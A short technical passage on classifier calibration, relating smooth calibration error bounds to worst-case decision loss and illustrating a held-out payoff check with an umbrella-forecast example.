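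Because of the square root, guaranteeing a decision loss of at most order 0.01 requires a smooth calibration error of order 0.0001. The earlier bound, smCE(f) ≤ √(gap_z(f)/2), guarantees an error that small only if the post-processing gap is at most 0.00000002 nats, which is far too small to detect on an ordinary test set.

These are worst cases, and a typical classifier doesn't reverse the order of risks exactly at the threshold. Someone who knows their threshold can check for this on held-out cases by comparing the average payoff from following the predictions with the payoffs from always acting and never acting. In the umbrella example, following the forecasts gives a payoff of 0, while always carrying an umbrella and never carrying one each give 0.5.
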